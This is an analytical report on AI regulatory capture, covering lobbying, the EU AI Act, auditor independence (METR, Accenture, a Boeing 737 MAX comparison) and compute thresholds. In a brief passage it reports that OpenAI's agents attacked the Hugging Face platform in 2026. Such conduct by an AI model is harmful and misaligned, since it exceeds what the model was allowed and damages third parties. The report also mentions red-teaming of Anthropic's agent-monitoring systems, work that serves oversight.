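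But some of the most prominent AI developers are worried about AI. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the Senate for a licensing agency in 2023, deferring to him would have led to stricter rules. Deference gives more influence to whichever experts legislators listen to, so it favours weak rules only if legislators hear mostly from companies that want them.

Researchers and journalists can pass industry's views on to policymakers. Universities lack the computing power to study large models, so academics often depend on companies for it and may choose projects that suit those companies. An AI ethics researcher told Wei and colleagues about talking with a group at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. The group was very critical of corporate influence, but a large percentage said they had been affiliated with Google's AI laboratory DeepMind at some point. Companies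 can also gain influence without changing anyone's views, by funding academics who already agree with them. Those academics will then publish more and become better known.

The clearest evidence of corporate influence on the media comes from an analysis of 1,000 articles on AI, which found that journalists quoted corporate sources by far the most and that none of the 25 most-quoted people and organisations came from civil society. *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) cites this analysis as evidence of media capture. But journalists can quote a company without agreeing with it, and Wei and colleagues also heard that some outlets are strongly hostile to technology companies.

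Some evidence goes against the idea that industry overwhelms regulators with technical information. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied 2,664 public comments on 40 proposed US rules and requests for information related to AI, using a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. In a comment of typical length, businesses cited about four sources, universities 2.4 times as many and civil society groups 2.3 times as many. Trade associations cited 1.7 times as many sources as businesses, and over three times as many legal ones, so companies may be leaving the detailed arguments to their associations.

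Tran and colleagues find little support for the view that industry can capture regulators through the information it submits in public comments alone. The number of citations does not measure how persuasive a comment is, and companies can also make their case in private meetings. Earlier research they review found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules, but also that about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments come with no change to the binding text.

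### Since early 2024

Since Wei's interviews, three American states and the EU have adopted rules for frontier AI, so companies have more reason to seek lenient enforcement. The experts Wei interviewed discussed lenient enforcement much less than the content of the rules.

Political spending has also grown, as one of the experts expected. Before the 2024 elections, Elon Musk gave $250 million to groups supporting Donald Trump. Birhane and colleagues report that in 2025 Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg pledged tens of millions of dollars to new political action committees that aim to promote industry-friendly policies. Musk had many interests in the election besides AI, so his donations are weaker evidence of attempts to influence AI policy than the committees are. The number of companies lobbying on AI also more than doubled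 between 2022 and 2024, according to a count that Yew and Judge cite.

Federal policy has moved in the direction these donors wanted. Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, and AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* describes a "total reversal" in the federal government's position. Most of Wei's experts might answer differently if asked today whether US policy is captured. The donations do not prove capture, because donors also give to politicians who already agree with them. An administration that opposes regulation in general might have issued the same order without help from AI companies.

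### Counting capture in the news

Birhane and colleagues looked for signs of capture in news reports. They first listed 27 patterns, which they call mechanisms of capture, from earlier research and their own discussions. The list ranges from bribery and lobbying to "hyping technologies" and "playing victim". Two team members then read each of 100 articles and marked the patterns they found.

They found 249 instances, with at least one in all but 11 articles. The most common categories were attempts to shape public debate and "elusion of law", which covers breaking or misinterpreting existing laws on competition, privacy, copyright and labour. The claim that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16 articles, and complaints about red tape appeared in 15.

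Of the 100 articles, 75 were Reuters reports published around four events: the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, and the final negotiations on the EU AI Act. The other 25 came from researchers' collection of articles about capture, so it is not surprising that all 25 showed it. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles from that collection but only 3 percent of the Reuters ones.

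That gap suggests news coverage is a poor way to measure private influence. A reporter at a summit can easily quote a minister who complains about red tape but will rarely see a lobbyist meet with an official. Public arguments may have ranked first partly because they are easier for reporters to observe.

Identifying the patterns also takes a lot of judgment. Before discussing their disagreements, the two readers marked exactly the same patterns in only 21 of the 100 articles, and in 35 they agreed on none. They then settled on a shared list, which removes simple mistakes, but a different team might have chosen a different list.

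Many of the 249 instances would not count as capture under Wei and colleagues' definition. A company that trains a model on pirated books may be breaking copyright law, but doing so does not influence a policymaker. The case would count as capture only if the authorities let the company go unpunished because of industry pressure.

Birhane and colleagues say that their results cannot show whether the patterns affected regulation, and Wei's interviews cannot show this either. Both studies can show that companies try to influence policy, and how. But they don't meet Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof, because they don't show that this influence shifted policy against the public interest.

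### Safety research as an argument against binding rules

Yew and Judge suspect companies of invoking safety to avoid binding rules, whereas people who fear barriers to entry suspect them of invoking it to get strict ones. Yew and Judge build on the legal scholar Tim Wu, who in 2003 described how computer code can reduce the burden of a law on a company, by helping the company either avoid the law or change it.

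A company may be able to avoid privacy laws by encrypting data. These laws usually apply to data that identifies people, so the company can argue that encrypted data falls outside them. In 2018 Google and Mastercard made a deal to match online advertisements with purchases in shops, using encrypted data. Google said that neither side could see the other's personally identifiable information. The encryption may have protected shoppers from some intrusions, but it also let Google learn more about whether its advertisements worked.

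The argument about changing the law concerns AI safety more directly. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI test their models for dangerous capabilities and promise to add safeguards if a model crosses a threshold. They present these tests as rigorous enough to support the promises. But in a 2024 letter to California about SB 1047, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the newness of the science of testing "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had also called the science "nascent" in 2023, when it urged the US government to help develop it. Yew and Judge see a loop in which more research makes the voluntary promises look more credible, while the need for more research postpones binding rules.

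A company can say without contradiction that a test is good enough for its own use but not yet for a law, because it can revise a flawed test within weeks, while a legislature may take years to correct a flawed law. Yew and Judge accept that the techniques may work as advertised. Their argument is strongest against a company that never says when the science would be mature enough for binding rules. If Anthropic did later support the Illinois law that requires published safety frameworks and yearly audits, that is evidence against reading its 2024 letter as a call to put off binding rules indefinitely. Anthropic also objected in the letter to prescriptive rules, which leaves room for other kinds.

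Government testing can reassure the public in a similar way. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models from the leading companies but often does not publish the results or say whether the companies acted on them. It cites security and commercial secrecy. Yew and Judge fear that such an institute may convince the public that private safety measures are sufficient. The institute's secrecy is documented, but they offer no evidence of its effect on public opinion or on legislators.

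### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is a good test of these claims because some of the companies' requests are public and can be compared with the law that followed.

In 2021, when the Act was still a proposal, Google asked lawmakers to make clear that it did not cover open-source software. Google also asked them to give priority to privacy technologies, some of which would prevent it from showing that its data met the Act's requirements. The final Act exempts free and open-source AI systems unless they are put to high-risk uses, fall under the Act's bans or are subject to certain transparency duties. It has no explicit exemption for privacy technologies. Google therefore got part of its first request and little, if any, of its second. Yew and Judge present the open-source exemption as the granting of Google's request, but that link is an inference, and lawmakers may have had their own reasons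 to protect open-source software.

By 2023 the main dispute was over general-purpose models. Industry opposed regulating them at all and also pushed for a higher computing threshold. One of Wei's experts said that 77 percent of the registered meetings on AI held by senior members of the European Commission that year were with industry. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who had become a shareholder in and adviser to the French AI company Mistral, lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company from some of the requirements. Lobbyists also appealed to governments' wish to protect their national AI companies.

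All this is good evidence that companies lobbied hard and had better access than their critics, but it is less clear how much they changed the Act. The Act regulates general-purpose models, so the companies that wanted them left out lost. Its computing threshold for the most demanding duties is a tenth of the one in Illinois, so those duties apply to models trained with less computing power. The duties might have been stricter without the lobbying, but nobody can tell that from the final text.

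Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, goes further and concludes from documents it obtained that technology companies reduced safety obligations and secured exemptions through years of pressure, covert groups and experts paid by the industry. Such documents can show what companies asked for and whom they met. It is harder to tell from them why officials agreed, and the conclusion that the pressure reduced the obligations depends on that too.

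The dispute continued after the Act became law, because much of its effect depends on more detailed documents. The Commission had a code of practice drawn up for developers of general-purpose models, and industry took part in the drafting. Critics cited by Birhane and colleagues say that each draft was weaker than the last, until protections for human rights became optional. Anyone can check this by comparing the drafts, but the drafters might have made the change either because companies objected or because they thought a code for model developers was the wrong place for those protections.

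One of Wei's experts suspected that some companies were deliberately slowing down the bodies that write technical standards for AI. This would be effective, because companies can reasonably ask for more time if the standards they are supposed to follow don't exist yet. But this was one person's suspicion, and companies may also argue over a standard for months because they disagree about it.

Most recently, the EU decided in 2026 to delay the rules for high-risk uses until December 2027 or later. Industry had called for a simpler AI Act, and the Commission took up that call before the whole Act was in force. Birhane and colleagues note that in October 2025 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, went from calling for simplification to openly calling for deregulation.

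Birhane and colleagues describe the Commission as a willing partner of industry. The sequence of events fits that description, but it would also fit if the Commission had independently come to fear for Europe's economy. Officials can give way to an industry without being asked. German authorities, for example, discussed withdrawing laws so that the country would stay attractive to technology companies. A government that weakens a rule because it fears losing investment may harm the public as much as one that gives in to lobbyists, but it is capture only if the industry deliberately brought the change about.

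People also disagree about whether the delay harms the public. People subject to automated decisions about jobs or loans will wait longer for protection, but rules that companies can't yet follow might not have protected them much. The delay mainly affects companies that build or use AI for particular high-risk purposes, such as recruitment or credit scoring. The duties for developers of general-purpose models, which matter most to people who worry about catastrophic risk, stayed in force.

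## When the auditors depend on the companies they check

Even a strict rule needs somebody to check whether companies follow it. Many AI laws and proposals give part of that work to an outside, or third-party, auditor. An auditor that depends on the company it checks may go easy on that company, and a government that relies on the auditor will not notice.

### Why outsiders do the checking

Few people know how to test frontier models, and most of them work for the companies that build those models. The best-known outside evaluator is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an American nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do without human help and whether their developers could lose control of them. It raised about $71 million in six months of 2026, according to METR's *Updates*. But Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports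 that its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said METR was struggling to hire enough researchers. A government agency paying civil service salaries would probably find hiring even harder.

The companies also hold the evidence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Instead, it gives evaluators access, and they publish their conclusions. Such access can reveal problems quickly. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, which METR reported in March 2026.

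### How dependence forms

Money is the most obvious route. If a company chooses and pays its auditor, an auditor who delivers bad news may lose the client.

The best evidence on this comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013), a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Each plant normally chose and paid its own pollution auditor, and auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool and had a second team recheck some readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and their plants then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the change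 in who paid. AI audits may also be harder to recheck than chimney readings, because two honest experts can disagree about whether a company's safety argument is convincing.

An auditor that takes no money from a company still needs access to its models and documents. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, said evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Reuters also saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such terms are common in business, but in AI the information a company most wants to keep secret may be what outsiders need to judge the risk.

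Auditors' career prospects can also make them dependent on the companies they check. Barnes wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, a series of forum posts, that METR has to compete with frontier companies for staff. An auditor who may later want a job at OpenAI has a reason not to embarrass it.

A company that volunteers for evaluation can also end the arrangement or pick a different evaluator. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that independent evaluators of frontier AI can inspect and warn but cannot stop anything. It adds that banking supervision also began as an agreement among the banks, and that legislators made it binding only later.

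### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify every new American airliner, but it has long let manufacturers' engineers approve much of the work on its behalf. In March 2019 its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate that the agency would need roughly 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all of the work itself.

Until 2009 the FAA appointed the Boeing engineers who acted on its behalf, and they dealt directly with FAA specialists. After that Boeing selected them, and they reported to Boeing managers. About 1,500 Boeing employees came to do this work, and an FAA office of just over 40 people oversaw them.

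During these years Boeing developed the 737 MAX, whose larger engines changed how the aircraft handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down automatically when sensor readings showed it was too high. At first, MCAS acted only when a sensor measuring the aircraft's angle to the airflow agreed with one measuring G-force, and it could move the horizontal stabiliser on the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. After flight tests, Boeing raised this limit to 2.5 degrees, let MCAS act at low speeds and dropped the G-force condition, so a single faulty angle sensor could set it off. Faulty readings did so on a flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

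The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that FAA flight-test staff knew about the stronger version of MCAS, but that key certification engineers said they did not. A House committee found that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation in a 2012 simulator test, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed pilots would respond in about four seconds. Several of the engineers who acted for the FAA knew about the test, but none of them told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the engineers in this role who replied said they had felt undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

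The *New York Times* reported in 2019 that Boeing had also lobbied for a law that made it harder for the FAA to take back delegated work. The law was signed weeks before the first crash. For that law, the evidence comes close to the standard of proof that Carpenter and Moss set for capture. But the FAA had already certified the MAX in 2017, so the law cannot explain the certification.

The FAA's failures went beyond delegation. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it, and the FAA let it keep flying. But while the FAA was delegating, large US airlines also had a remarkable safety record, with one passenger killed in an accident between the spring of 2009 and the first MAX crash. Congress therefore kept the system, but in December 2020 it passed a law that let the FAA approve the individual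 engineers again and penalised managers who interfere with their work.

AI evaluators also face a much larger company that knows far more than they do. Anthropic has given six METR employees access to assess AI risks. Jacob Krell, a security specialist, said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and noted that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. He expected such a small group to do sound work in the areas it reached and to miss the rest.

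The two cases differ in other respects. Boeing employed the people who checked its designs, while METR's staff do not work for Anthropic. The FAA could have refused to certify the aircraft, but AI evaluators have no certificate to withhold. Aviation also had detailed written standards for how often a critical system may fail. Embedded evaluators work inside an AI company with access close to an employee's, but nobody has yet agreed on what they should see or how they should report it, as Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges.

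The most worrying difference between aviation and AI is that an AI system could cause a catastrophe that can't be reversed. Two crashes in five months exposed the faults in the Boeing 737 MAX, and regulators around the world grounded it within days of the second. People who fear an AI catastrophe can't count on correcting faults after a failure, so they have more reason than aviation regulators to find out in advance whether the auditors are independent.

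### What laws and companies promise

Illinois's SB 315 requires the largest AI developers to pay for an independent audit every year, so a company can't escape scrutiny by ending a voluntary partnership. But the company is still the auditor's customer, as in Gujarat's ordinary audit system, and the audit's independence will depend on how well the state enforces the law.

California's AB 1405, a bill introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to join a public state register before they carry out audits under state law. It would also set rules against conflicts of interest and let people report auditors' misconduct. It would not require any company to have an audit, so it would work best alongside a law like the one in Illinois. Registration also makes it possible to expel a bad auditor from the market, a stronger threat than losing one client.

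The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed in late September 2026, requires much less. The companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. According to Reuters, the one-page text doesn't specify how the reviews should work. A company could therefore keep its promise by hiring a friendly auditor under a narrow contract.

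In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluation as part of wider proposals for slowing AI development, and Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. Amodei wanted evaluators to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it sought only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports.

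Ten days later, Anthropic announced its terms with METR. They are better than the early negotiations suggested, to judge by Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic is setting up three levels of access:

| Level | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First (SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit) | narrow investigations | only with Anthropic's approval |
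| Second | more information | no approval needed, but Anthropic can redact |
| Third (METR) | similar to an employee's | similar to the second level |

At the upper two levels, evaluators can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing what it covers. METR still has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic has given up any veto over METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it decides which evaluators reach which level. An evaluator at the first level may reasonably think that a harsh report will not help it move up, although Anthropic presents the restrictions at that level as a way to build a working relationship with new evaluators.

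The right to challenge redactions matters only if evaluators use it. In November 2026 METR published a study suggesting that AI might have doubled the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the study as heavily redacted. Heavy redaction can be legitimate, particularly in a study of how a company does its research, but readers then have to trust METR that nothing essential is missing.

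### Is METR independent of Anthropic?

David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, doubts that METR deserves this trust. In a post that Townhall (2026) reprinted, he called it "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* alleges more specifically that part of METR's money comes from Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker whose co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

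In its funding statement, METR responds to the general suspicion without naming Sacks. It is funded by donations, apart from a small contract with the EU's AI Office. It has accepted no funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier AI companies. It also takes no payment for assessing companies, according to METR's *Featured Research*. Other research groups have different policies. Epoch AI's *Support us* page, for instance, lists paid work for Anthropic and xAI.

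METR's list of donors does not include Open Philanthropy or Coefficient Giving, the name it adopted in 2025. But the list is incomplete, since it ends by thanking "many others". Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million in grants to the Alignment Research Center in 2022, when METR was still a team there. So the charge has a basis in METR's early history, but METR's statement doesn't show whether it is still true.

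Sacks's broader phrase about investors has more support. METR's own list includes the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly gives away Jaan Tallinn's money, and Schmidt Sciences, which Eric Schmidt co-founded. Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, and Schmidt took part in it. METR's funding statement excludes money from AI companies and their employees, but not from their shareholders.

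This overlap is a conflict of interest, though probably a mild one. METR has many donors, so it could keep operating if it lost one. Tallinn has also spent years warning about the dangers of AI, so he may well want Anthropic to face strict scrutiny. METR could still strengthen its credibility by publishing how much each large donor gives and which of them own shares in the companies it assesses.

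The ties among staff are closer. METR employs former staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR, la organización que Anthropic propone* (2026) notes. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes this disclosure and argues that an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit. That is a fair standard, but accountancy has thousands of qualified people to choose from. Barnes says METR hires from the same circle because companies' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they train their models, which few others can follow. METR says it reduces conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest in its reports.

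METR's public criticism of Anthropic is evidence that it does not simply protect the company. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Among other things, METR objected to a staff survey with too small a sample and poorly framed questions. But criticism of an argument harms a company much less than a finding that it should withdraw a model, and METR has not yet had to publish such a finding about Anthropic.

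The clearest sign of dependence comes from METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, which investigated how OpenAI's agents came to attack the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. They planned two days at OpenAI but needed six because they found gaps in the data, and they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. After hearing from OpenAI, they changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their report, though they said they removed nothing important to their conclusions except nonpublic information that OpenAI redacted. They also admitted that they made drafting and redaction decisions partly out of worry that they would deter developers from inviting outside investigators after serious incidents, as Reuters reports.

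METR takes no money from OpenAI, so a ban on payments would not have helped. The pressure came from METR's need for OpenAI to give it access again. That dependence is a bigger problem than METR's donors, whom some critics concentrate on, and only a legal right to investigate would remove it.

### The Accenture contract

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its first embedded evaluator would be Faculty, the specialist AI business of the large consulting company Accenture. *The American Conservative* wrote that Anthropic would pay Accenture $1 billion over five years, but Anthropic said that it and Accenture "each expect to invest at least $1 billion" in building capacity for such work. Neither investment is a fee. Anthropic's could include spending on its own staff and computing, or on other evaluators, and the other half of the announced total is Accenture's own money.

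The critics are right that Anthropic pays its evaluator, Accenture. ANI's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that Anthropic funds the work directly for now but would prefer government or pooled funding in the long run. The amount it pays Accenture is not public. METR and other nonprofits would use their own money.

Even if Accenture received all of Anthropic's $1 billion, the sum would be small for a company of its size. ABC Money's *Accenture-Anthropic Deal Puts $1bn Each Behind AI Safety* (2026) reports that each side will contribute about $200 million a year and that Accenture's revenue was $18.72 billion in a single quarter. Anthropic's yearly contribution is therefore about 0.3 percent of Accenture's annual revenue. The money may matter far more to Faculty, whose staff will do the evaluating.

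Accenture's other business creates a larger conflict. In December 2025 Anthropic and Accenture formed a joint business group to sell services built on Anthropic's model Claude to other companies, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture employees to use it. If Faculty found that Claude was unsafe, the finding would damage a product that its parent company sells. American law has restricted similar conflicts in financial auditing since 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed, by limiting the other services that auditors can sell to the companies they audit. Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services in a single year.

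Anthropic's criteria for evaluators require that they own no shares in the company and don't depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture may be large enough to pass the financial test, but its joint business with Anthropic makes it hard to call Accenture disinterested. It still has a reason to be honest, because the agreement lets it sell the same service to other developers, who would gain little from a certificate that nobody believes.

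### Markets for regulation

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed making such a market part of the law. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they suggest that governments decide what outcomes they want, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every company in the industry would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The government would supervise the regulators instead of the companies, and would withdraw the licence of any regulator that failed to achieve the required outcomes.

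Private regulators are attractive because they could pay salaries that governments can't, and competition would give them a reason to invent better methods. If two of them achieved the same level of safety, developers would choose the one that wasted less of their time. Competition could also raise standards if customers or insurers trusted some certificates more than others, because developers would then pay for a strict regulator.

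Developers may instead choose the auditor who asks the fewest questions. This happened with credit ratings, where companies that issue bonds choose and pay the agencies that rate them. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied the growth of Fitch, the third large agency after Moody's and Standard & Poor's. As Fitch gained market share, the other two gave higher ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting defaults.

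Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by checking results. That should work for car accidents, which happen often enough to count. It works badly for catastrophes. Suppose, with invented figures, that the companies under a strict regulator have a 1 percent chance of a disaster each year, and those under a lax one have a 5 percent chance. The chance of five years without a disaster is

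0.99^5 ≈ 95% under the strict regulator, and 0.95^5 ≈ 77% under the lax one.

Five quiet years are therefore only about 1.2 times as likely under the strict regulator as under the other, so they give the government almost no evidence of which is which. The government would have to judge the regulators by their methods, which requires much of the expertise it lacked in the first place.

California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, resembles such a market, except that developers could stay out of it. The state's attorney general would designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would gain a defence against some lawsuits over injuries and damage to property. That defence is a stronger incentive to get certified than a good reputation, but it also makes a lenient certifier more harmful. A developer with an undeserved certificate would be no safer than before, and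 the people it harmed would find it harder to win compensation. The attorney general could revoke a certifier's designation, and much would depend on whether that office could recognise a bad certifier before a disaster happened.

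## How rules can miss the danger or move development elsewhere

Regulation can fail even if no company has shaped it to its own advantage. Legislators may target the wrong danger, write a rule that the technology soon outgrows, or push development to a country without such a rule. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, a 2023 forum post, illustrates failures like these with short invented scenes about a fictional US agency, the AI and ML Safety Administration. The writer doesn't expect every scene to come true, and some of them exclude each other, but strongly expects more than one of the patterns to appear if heavy regulation passes. The scenes are useful because they spell out the steps by which a safety rule could make people less safe, but they are not evidence that this will happen.

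### Safety staff and outdated rules

Alice works on a company's alignment and safety team. The new model is slightly worse than the last one at recognising faces with tattoos or heavy piercings, and the agency will not approve it until she fixes this. She thinks the defect hardly matters and is much more worried that the model has dangerous capabilities nobody has found, but Congress wrote the rules before the technical advance that might have produced those capabilities. Her manager tells her to work only on the approval or lose her job.

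Legislators write rules for the dangers they know about, and the rules stay the same as the technology changes. A company can't sell its model until it meets those rules, so it assigns the compliance work to its safety staff, who stop looking for other dangers. The company can then release a dangerous model that has passed every official check.

The reassignment of safety staff is the step most open to doubt. A company with billions in revenue can hire other people to deal with a regulator, including lawyers and ordinary testers who can do much of the work. Reassignment is more likely if the rule demands technical tests that only a few specialists can run. The rule's effect also depends on what the company would have done without it. In the scene, Alice has already spent two months looking for dangers and a colleague has spent another month, but they have found nothing and senior managers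 have lost patience. Without the agency, the company might have released the model sooner.

### Approval for familiar applicants

In another scene, two researchers want computing power for a risk-free interpretability experiment, which would study what happens inside a model. The agency refuses them again without explanation, while approving huge training runs for leading AI companies and for defence contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir.

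One of the researchers explains that a coalition with incompatible goals created the agency, so it has procedures but no coherent purpose. Officials designed the forms around the requests large organisations usually make. Those organisations complete them easily and have dealt with the government for years. Officials turn down an unusual request from a small group because it fits none of the categories. Work on more capable AI continues, while some of the research that might make it safer stops.

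This chain depends on the agency controlling small experiments. Interpretability researchers mostly study models that already exist, which takes far less computing power than training a frontier model. Under a law like the one in Illinois, they don't need permission. The danger is real under a rule that rations computing power in general, but exempting small experiments would remove most of that danger.

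### The regulatory alignment problem

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), the full paper behind the Stanford HAI brief, examines why AI rules might miss their targets. It covers public disclosure, registration with the government, licensing and auditing. The title refers to the alignment problem in AI, in which a developer can give a system an objective that fails to capture what the developer wanted. A legislature can make the same mistake when it writes a rule.

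The paper divides the problem into two parts. "Regulatory mismatch" means that complying with a rule does little to reduce the harm that prompted the rule. "Value conflict" means that progress towards one regulatory goal sets back another.

Guha and colleagues use biological weapons as their main example of mismatch. In 2023 researchers at MIT reported that students with no scientific training had used chatbots for an hour and received the names of four potential pandemic pathogens, along with advice on how to obtain them. Some people concluded that governments should restrict large language models. Guha and colleagues found that Wikipedia gave substantially similar pointers, and suggested that inspecting laboratories and companies that make DNA to order might prevent more harm than restricting the models. Their comparison with Wikipedia applies to the chatbots of 2023 and is weak evidence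 about the much more capable models of 2026. Their suggestion about inspections holds up better, because anyone who wants to make a pathogen needs materials, wherever they got the instructions.

Conflicts between values are easier to document. To find out whether an AI system treats racial groups unequally, an agency needs data on race, but privacy law requires it to collect as little personal data as possible. When a presidential order required US agencies to assess racial equity, 21 of 25 said that data problems hindered this work. Similarly, limits on open-weight models may keep them from terrorists, but also from outside researchers who would find their flaws.

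Each kind of rule also needs technical knowledge and official capacity that may not exist:

| Kind of rule | Missing technical knowledge | Missing capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | developers cannot reliably predict a model's effects or explain its answers | staff who know what to ask for and can check the replies |
| Registration | no agreed way to measure dangerous capabilities | time to process the filings (one website alone held over 120,000 models) |
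| Licensing | no standard test for a model that people can use for almost anything | experts who can approve models, watch them and withdraw licences |
| Auditing | few agreed criteria for auditors to apply | a body that keeps auditors independent |

General-purpose AI models are harder to license than cars. A crash test imitates common accidents, but a general-purpose model has no typical use for a test to imitate. Its abilities can also grow after approval, when users connect it to other software or train it further. Licensing is easier when an AI product has one purpose. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 950 medical devices that use AI by August 2024.

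Regulators must also decide which of an AI system's frequent updates need fresh approval. If every update needs it, companies will be slow to fix faults, but if few do, companies can use the exemption to avoid review. *Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world*, another forum post, predicts that companies will pass off new and more dangerous models as slight improvements on old ones to avoid the cost of recertification, and compares this to the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing did go to great lengths to keep the MAX similar enough to older 737s that their pilots would not need simulator training. The FDA has begun to deal with the problem by letting a medical device's first approval cover a range of updates that the maker describes in advance.

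Fewer than 1 percent of people who completed a PhD in AI in 2022 went to work for the government. But the paper's best evidence about government capacity comes from clinical trials, where enforcing the reporting rule is much simpler than judging AI. American law requires the sponsors of many trials to record their results in a public database, and those who are late can be fined thousands of dollars a day. In one sample of trials, almost 55 percent broke the rule, and officials had avoided punishing anyone. If the government doesn't enforce a deadline that anyone can check, it may do no better with a duty to report "dangerous capabilities", which nobody has defined precisely.

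These problems don't justify rejecting all regulation. Most laws involve some conflict between goals, so a critic has to show that a particular conflict outweighs the rule's benefits. Guha and colleagues recommend starting with mandatory and voluntary reports of AI incidents and with third-party audits under government oversight, and they advise against a new agency for all of AI. Incident reports require less expertise than licensing, and officials don't need to predict every danger. But the reports arrive after something has gone wrong, so they will help with dangers that first appear in a mild form and not with a catastrophe that comes without warning.

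### How a computing threshold goes out of date

The computing thresholds in AI laws can miss dangerous models because legislators use computing power as a stand-in for danger. Over time, a fixed threshold catches more companies, but it also starts to miss models as capable as the ones legislators had in mind, because developers learn to achieve the same results with less computing power.

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use an earlier estimate that better algorithms make a given amount of computing power 2.8 times as effective each year, which means it doubles about every eight months. At that rate, matching a model that took 10^26 operations to train will, after *t* years, take

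10^26 / 2.8^t operations.

Hardware also gets cheaper. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing each year, as the paper assumes, the cost of matching the model falls by a factor of 2.8 × 1.4, or about 3.9, every year. The starting cost of $100 million in this table is invented:

| Years after the law passes | Operations needed for the same capability | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | $100 million |
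| 1 | 3.6 × 10^25 | $26 million |
| 2 | 1.3 × 10^25 | $6.5 million |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^24 | $1.7 million |

A developer could therefore train an equally capable model a year later with about a third of the computing power and fall below the 10^26 threshold. After two years and three months, a model of the same capability would also fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25. To keep covering such models, legislators would have to cut the threshold by 64 percent every year. Each cut would bring in developers with less money, so compliance costs would again become a problem for small companies.

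How much this matters depends on the danger. If models become dangerous at a fixed level of capability, for example when they can guide an amateur through making a pathogen, the table describes a serious loophole. A fixed threshold works better if the main danger comes from whichever models are the most capable at the time. The leading companies keep using more computing power, so their newest models will stay above the threshold.

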